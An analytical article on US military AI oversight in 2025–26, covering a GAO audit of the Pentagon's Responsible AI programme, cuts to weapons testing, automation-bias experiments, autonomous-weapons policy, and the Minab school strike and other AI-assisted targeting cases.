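### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and six broad tenets in May 2021, on topics including governance, requirements and troops' trust in AI. In 2022 it drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction.

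GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the NGA and two other defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

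- Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said that they had not.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know.
- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities.

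The four offices that found no risks are more of a concern than the six that did, which had at least looked for them. Any system that recognises targets or acts for itself has some risks, though Czyz said a few of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about requirements matter because testers check a system against its requirements. If no requirement mentions performance in unfamiliar conditions, for example, the system can pass every test without anyone having examined how it performs in them.

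The Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey covered fewer than 3% of the Pentagon's AI projects, and GAO warned that the results might not hold for the rest. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had counted 378 projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, when the Pentagon was moving more slowly than it is now. Hegseth told the department to move faster in his January 2026 strategy.

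In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganisation. In April 2026, four years after the Pentagon published its responsible AI plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the different parts of the Pentagon are meant to share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had got in the way, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four organisations had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was designing its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others did. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting out who does what or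 how often it should meet.

GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. GAO also asked Congress to consider enforcing two older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, one would have the Pentagon define who is responsible for collaboration on AI, and the other would have it put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce and set a timetable for that work.

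This audit shows that the Pentagon left much of its own plan for checking AI undone, even before speed became the priority. Because the audit covered offices and procedures, it doesn't show whether any of the ten systems works well.

The plan's aims have also changed. In 2022 the Pentagon argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption, because troops would be more willing to use systems they had reason to trust. Under the January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI also means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A supplier's restrictions on use have little to do with whether its model works, though a buyer may reasonably consider them.

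### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order cut the office's staff of 94 by about half, and its 126 authorised civilian posts by about three-quarters.

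The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had regained some staff by September 2025, bringing it to 45 positions. But Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025. Not all of that drop is due to the staff cuts, since some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended.

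GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also examines the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route the Pentagon uses to buy new weapons. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, and its staff feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests the law would otherwise require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth" of oversight. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

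The armed services still have their own test teams, and DOT&E's work covers ships and aircraft as well as AI. But DOT&E staff told GAO that they now lacked expertise in electronic warfare in particular. Testers would need that expertise to judge how well Maven would work under Chinese jamming.

### Secrecy as a second black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that national security agencies already hide much of their work from the public. AI adds a second black box, because even officials inside an agency may not know why a system recommended something. She says this makes it much harder to tell whether the agency is acting lawfully and competently, or to make it give reasons and answer for its mistakes.

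Secrecy makes an opaque system even harder to check, as a civilian case shows. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica studied software that scored defendants in Florida on their risk of committing another crime. They couldn't see the formula, but they could compare the scores of more than 7,000 people with their later criminal records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Nobody outside the government can make the same comparison for Maven, because its recommendations and most of the evidence about the targets are secret.

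People with security clearances have to oversee military and intelligence AI, mainly congressional committees, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers. They can demand documents, but few could judge whether a neural network had been tested well. Deeks wants Congress to pass a law for the riskiest uses, modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve operations and inform Congress.

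Two answers to GAO's survey fit her argument well. The Marine Corps said that the Pentagon's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, so secrecy had hindered the testers themselves. The Air Force complained that suppliers' models were not transparent about their data or algorithms. Commercial secrecy is arguably a third layer, though the Pentagon is a big enough buyer that it could remove some of it by contract.

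In 2026 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, took its annual reports off the public internet, including those from past years. The law requires it to publish them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation.

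The official has a point. If the Pentagon announced that a detector failed in snow, an enemy would move its launchers when it snowed. That risk justifies keeping particular weaknesses secret, but not withholding even a rough count of how many systems DOT&E tested and how many failed.

### Can use in the field replace a test?

Hegseth responds to the critics that slow testing also leads to deaths. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In other words, he would rather buy some systems that turn out badly than send troops to war without systems they need.

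For example, in February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles with hulls that could deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The Pentagon didn't start buying them in large numbers until 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority. It tested the vehicles while factories were already making them, and fixed problems as it found them. Troops died in weaker vehicles during the two-year delay. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more evaluation of AI, write that the barriers the Pentagon has removed since early 2025 were "long overdue for removal".

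Supporters of fast deployment also argue that use in the field is a test, and in some ways a better one. It takes place in real weather with real users, so it reduces distribution shift. At Scarlet Dragon, for example, the operators noticed when the algorithms' accuracy fell.

But field use reveals some mistakes much more readily than others. In the launcher example, analysts who check all 189 alerts will find the 99 false ones. The ten missed launchers are among the other 9,811 objects, and a random check of 1,000 of those would find only about one. On a test range, the testers know where every launcher is and can count the misses. The bomb-resistant vehicles were well suited to testing in use because everyone could see whether the crew survived an explosion.

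To learn from field use, the Pentagon would also need to record what the system recommended and what turned out to be true. It would need to start with a few units so that it could stop if the results were bad. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing a model into use can be self-defeating, because troops may learn to distrust it and stop using it if nobody has worked out where it fails.

The first demonstrations of the seven projects in Hegseth's January strategy were due in July 2026 and could have provided evidence for his side. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' progress. This doesn't mean the projects failed, since six months was a very short time.

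### What Congress has required and proposed

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive rather than a law, and was last updated in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but has never clearly defined "appropriate". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

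So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act of December 2025 also requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. If the Pentagon keeps to the 30-day schedule, it will have fielded several generations of models by then.

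In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed rules for military AI in its draft of the next annual defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. Senator Mark Kelly contributed part of the text, aiming to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

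The committee is open to military AI. Its Republican majority accepted language written mainly by Democrats, and the draft includes an instruction for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft's most important effect might be to put the directive's review process into law, so that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it.

Two of the provisions would be hard to carry out. One would require systems to record the data and "logic" behind each choice of target. For a neural network, the Pentagon could store the pictures, the model's version and its scores. Those records would be very useful to an investigator, but nobody can yet write down the network's full logic. The other provision would require DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to make sure that AI systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut its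 budget by two-thirds.

The draft also would not settle whether a person who can intervene is really in control. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask what happens when a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

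The AI provisions may change or disappear, because the House and Senate were still negotiating the final act when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Their supporters will soon be in a stronger position. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

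## How people judge AI recommendations

When Maven recommends a target, the officer who approves the strike is the last safeguard against a mistake. Officers can fail in this role through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours following it.

How much checking is enough depends on how reliable the officer and the software are. Suppose an officer has to decide whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. Alone, the officer is right 80% of the time, and the software is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree, the chance that the software is right is

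0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

The officer should usually defer to the software. But if snow lowers the software's accuracy to 60%, the chance falls to 27%, and the officer should usually overrule it. Officers can judge this correctly only if someone has told them how snow affects the software's accuracy.

Automation bias can also lead people to miss things. If the software doesn't flag a launcher, an officer may never look for one.

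### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The jet's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy fighter for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

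Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Aircraft normally launch such missiles, and Iraq's air force never took off during the invasion, so almost any alert for one would be false.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. An officer with one minute to decide, no identification signal and a warning of an incoming missile has little reason to refuse to fire, and the officer's superiors had chosen the settings and the training.

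The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The ship's records showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A rule to always be sceptical of the machine would not have helped.

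### Does a little knowledge make people trust AI too much?

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

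In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

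The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The 16% comes from a fitted curve with few people at its far end, and only 25 participants answered both of the knowledge questions correctly. The study also counted any switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. On average, participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing, so it was quite sensible for them to take advice from an adviser that had apparently been extensively tested.

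The researchers didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so the study doesn't show that a short course would make people more trusting. But it gives the Pentagon a reason to check whether its own courses have that effect.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they measured mistakes directly. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustments for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI.

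The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% from those still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

These results are encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain them, but other factors may also have contributed. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar.

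Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful, because if the advice was correct in about half the trials, the cadets would have had to reject almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include rounds in which a participant already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

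Another reason the experiment probably underestimates automation bias in targeting is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven users usually see the software's label first. Participants also weren't tired, had no commander waiting, and hadn't seen a long run of correct recommendations that would make them relax.

People make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and a wary reviewer catches 60, so 40 get through. A better program makes ten mistakes, and although the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just one, only nine get through. But if the weather changes and the program starts making 300 mistakes in 1,000, a reviewer who still catches one in ten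 will let 270 through.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants included no serving officers or intelligence analysts. The adviser labeled aircraft and was not a language model, which can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

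### Eighty-six seconds per target

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. As War on the Rocks calculates, that leaves roughly 86 seconds per decision. The figure assumes one reviewer who takes the targets in turn and never rests. More generally,

time per target = 86,400 seconds × reviewers on duty / targets

With ten reviewers, each target would get about 14 minutes of review. Giving each target a full hour would require 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 84 people working 12-hour shifts, which a force the size of Central Command could provide.

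The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how long they spent on each target. No single commander could have examined all 1,000 targets closely that day. The review may still have been careful, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. If ten reviewers split 900 old targets and spent five minutes reconfirming each, they would have 165 working hours left for 100 new ones, or 99 minutes per target.

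Staff may instead have spent weeks on command bunkers and a minute on a truck that appeared that morning. An average doesn't show which happened. An early review also doesn't guarantee a good decision later, because a building that was a barracks when an analyst checked it may have another use by the day of the strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Pentagon policy doesn't set a minimum time for review. Its main rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, notes that the earlier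 version also lacked the ban and the "human in the loop" requirement.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops get them, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects such as missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt.

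The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system. It largely doesn't cover Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire anything. It does cover a missile that hits a target from Maven's list, but the missile counts at most as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review.

The classification therefore depends on a human decision whose quality the directive does not measure. For weapons, the directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and it requires the armed services to certify that operators are suitably trained. These requirements apply much more clearly to the missile than to the software that proposed the target.

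CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The rules would then cover the stages where much of the decision now takes place. But the kill chain includes maps, databases and message software, and if every update to these needed approval from three senior officials, the process would soon stop working. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets.

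The law does little to ensure that people scrutinize AI recommendations. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they can use AI. Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Both claims could be true even if those humans approved everything the software proposed.

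President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That would settle who may give the orders, but not how well they understand the weapon. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

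Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he worried that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to expel US forces. He also asked about recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 text largely leaves out.

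The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text by early December. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote both aircraft experiments, was the official responsible for the 2023 update. The Senate's draft defence act would put parts of the directive into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill also doesn't explain in detail what human judgment would look like.

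### What an approval button proves

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but doesn't write bills, discussed this question on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn said at the hearing that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. According to Military Times, the witnesses mainly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

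Mysyshyn's point is right, and it is possible to make it more exact. If the software proposes a wrong target with probability e, and the reviewer stops a share c of the wrong ones, the chance that a proposal leads to a wrong strike is

e × (1 − c)

The button allows c to be above zero but doesn't guarantee it. A reviewer who sees only a symbol and a label can't detect that the label is wrong, even with an hour to spare, and one who has all the evidence can't use it in ten seconds. The Pentagon could answer the critics by measuring c.

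The share of recommendations that officers reject is a poor measure of how carefully they review them. If they reject 2%, the software may be excellent, or the officers may be approving almost everything without checking.

### What operators and officials learn about AI

According to Kahn and colleagues, all future army officers at West Point learn to work with AI tools, including those who study English or politics. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine".

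Much less is public about what generals and senior civilians learn, though they affect everyone's review by setting the number of targets per day and the number of people who check them. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The error would then be the organisation's, and training operators better wouldn't fix it.

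In December 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It had defined the relevant kinds of work but had not labelled the posts in its personnel databases or assigned anyone to finish doing so. A command therefore could not use those databases to check whether it had enough people to question a supplier's test results.

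GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon partly agreed with them. In August 2024 it promised to label the posts by September 2026, though it said it needed more money for this, and to finish assigning responsibility by March 2027. A year later it had told GAO nothing more. Two recommendations were still open, and GAO considered the third partly addressed.

According to Crowell & Moring, the June memorandum seeks to bring in AI specialists from private companies through a national security "reserve", but doesn't explain how it would work. These specialists could help test models, but they would be less useful to an officer on a night shift who has to decide whether to believe a label.

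### Ways to improve human review

Training works better when it includes the software's failures. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some participants to a diagnostic program's failures during practice. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. The experiment was small and used an industrial task, but the finding fits the Patriot case, where the crew had little practice with false alarms. Units that use Maven could train on pictures it got wrong.

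A display can also show the software's confidence. Psychologists John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported in 2006 that pilots in a simulator handled ice on the wings better when a decision aid continuously updated its confidence than when it showed only its overall reliability. This helps only if the confidence figures are accurate. The Air Force's target-recognition program gave far too high figures for unfamiliar pictures, and displaying them would have made matters worse. A warning that the current picture is unlike those in the tests might be more useful.

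Supervisors could also plant errors among the AI's recommendations. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, partly because people are bad at noticing rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures of cluttered objects missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. People who check the recommendations of good targeting software have the same problem, because wrong targets are rare.

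Planted errors would keep reviewers alert and would also measure c, the share of errors they catch. If a command planted 100 false targets and its reviewers stopped 80, it would know that they catch roughly 70% to 90% of errors of that kind. There seems to be no public trial of this in military targeting. A planted target could reach a pilot, so a command would do better to start with exercises or use a separate copy of the system.

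Slower approval makes sense for targets that will still be there tomorrow. Officers could approve a strike on a mobile launcher within minutes but wait for a new picture and a second reviewer before striking a building. The best evidence that this would help comes from civilian experiments. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. But participants disliked the designs that helped most, and officers under pressure would probably try to bypass them.

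An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. A second model might be faster than a person at detecting that a target is close to a hospital, or that three reports came from one source. The article acknowledges that checking a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and it reports no test of the idea. If both models made the same mistake, an officer who saw them agree would be even less likely to question the recommendation.

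## What combat use has shown

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Teachers had just phoned parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Critics soon blamed AI because US forces were using the Maven Smart System to work through their targets. More than nine months later, it is still unclear how much AI contributed to the strike.

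### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that satellite pictures show a wall between the building and the base since 2015, a separate entrance by early 2016, and a play area by 2017. An American analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. The database therefore still listed the building as a military site, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

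Old entries on a target list become dangerous even if buildings rarely change use. If one military site in 500 becomes civilian each year, about 20 of 1,000 entries that nobody has rechecked for ten years would now be civilian. Software that identified every listed building perfectly by its coordinates would still send missiles to those 20.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*).

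### Was AI to blame?

The accounts from March mostly blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the mistake, and officials told the paper that human error was more likely. Former military officials said much the same to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and thought the base had probably been on a list that the US military had compiled over decades, long before Maven. A former defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

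A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to AI, finding that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" all contributed to the strike, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Klare had also described a preliminary military assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

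These accounts are compatible if "AI-generated" means that Maven assembled and ranked a list from existing records. In that case, people made the original mistake and Maven included it in the list. Officers may have trusted the entry more because it came with precise coordinates and a priority. Maven may also have contributed by making it possible to attack so many sites in one day, which left less time to recheck each one. Three people familiar with target vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale.

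None of the published evidence shows that a model labelled an image of the school as a military building, or that Claude misreported anything about it. The strike might also have happened without Maven, since the old entry would still have been there and commanders could still have ignored the warnings. The outdated data and the bypassed alerts are much better established than any particular AI failure.

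The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April. CNN reported in July that commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the relevant imagery and other evidence. A US official replied that the special investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that longstanding failures had caused the delay. By October the report was nearly complete, but Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections. The Russian news site 72news, citing The Atlantic, reported that the cause was still officially unexplained on 22 November. Both chambers' defence bills contain provisions to force the report's release. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible.

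### "No way of knowing"

An earlier strike in Iraq shows how hard it can be to establish whether the military used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

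Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI was the source of the error. A Central Command spokesperson first answered that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

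The second answer makes the first much less reassuring. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. Investigators who don't ask about software will find no indication that it was used. An informant's tip may have led the military to the car, or an algorithm may have marked it first. Even if an algorithm did, it might have had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death, because he was near the target and the crew may not have seen him.

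To answer the question, the Pentagon would have needed a short record of the strike listing the software that contributed, its version, what it recommended, who checked the recommendation and what evidence they had. Ordinary computer systems already log this kind of information, so cost is a weak reason for not keeping such a record.

### The office that was supposed to keep count

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and learn from its mistakes. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. In May 2026 the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully carried out any of the objectives.

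Progress was reasonable until February 2025, by which time seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete. A shared database for reports of civilian harm was on course to open that October. Then the acting policy chief and the army secretary each proposed to cut back or abolish the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the army had stopped paying for the database, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the specialists had left. Central Command was by then at war with Iran, and its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one full-time employee, according to an April letter from senators published by Senator Luján's office (2026).

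Some of the trouble began before 2025. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and a committee that took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. The Joint Staff disputed several of these conclusions, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

Some of the abandoned work would have helped people use AI recommendations more carefully. The army restarted a course for "red teams", independent groups that challenge a plan and look for mistaken targets, but then stopped funding the instructors. The plan also called for common terms for certainty, so that an intelligence analyst's "possible" would mean the same thing to the officer planning a strike. The inspector general doubted that the Joint Staff's work on this met the plan's intent.

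The civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in July in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The assistant could help a small staff read reports faster, but it can't compare new cases with records that weren't kept. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's review a "whitewash". On the day the review became public, the commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means of corroborating reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the military could have used the scrapped database to do so.

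The inspector general asked for a plan to ensure that the Pentagon complies with the law on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's policy chief, whose office is responsible for that compliance, did not agree that a plan was needed.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports from Gaza describe software playing a more direct part in choosing targets than is known from Minab. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its makers trained it on information about known members to find people with similar patterns of contacts and behaviour. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people as suspected members. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings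 to attack.

According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand early in the war, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved the system for wide use. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the people wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

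The 10% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on who counts as a member and on the score at which the army put someone on the list. Someone who worked on the system said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom that person did not consider militants. Commanders who wanted more targets could lower the score, which would add weaker cases, so an error rate measured at one cut-off wouldn't apply at another.

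One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name and reported adding only "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man it had marked by mistake because his phone was second-hand.

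The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

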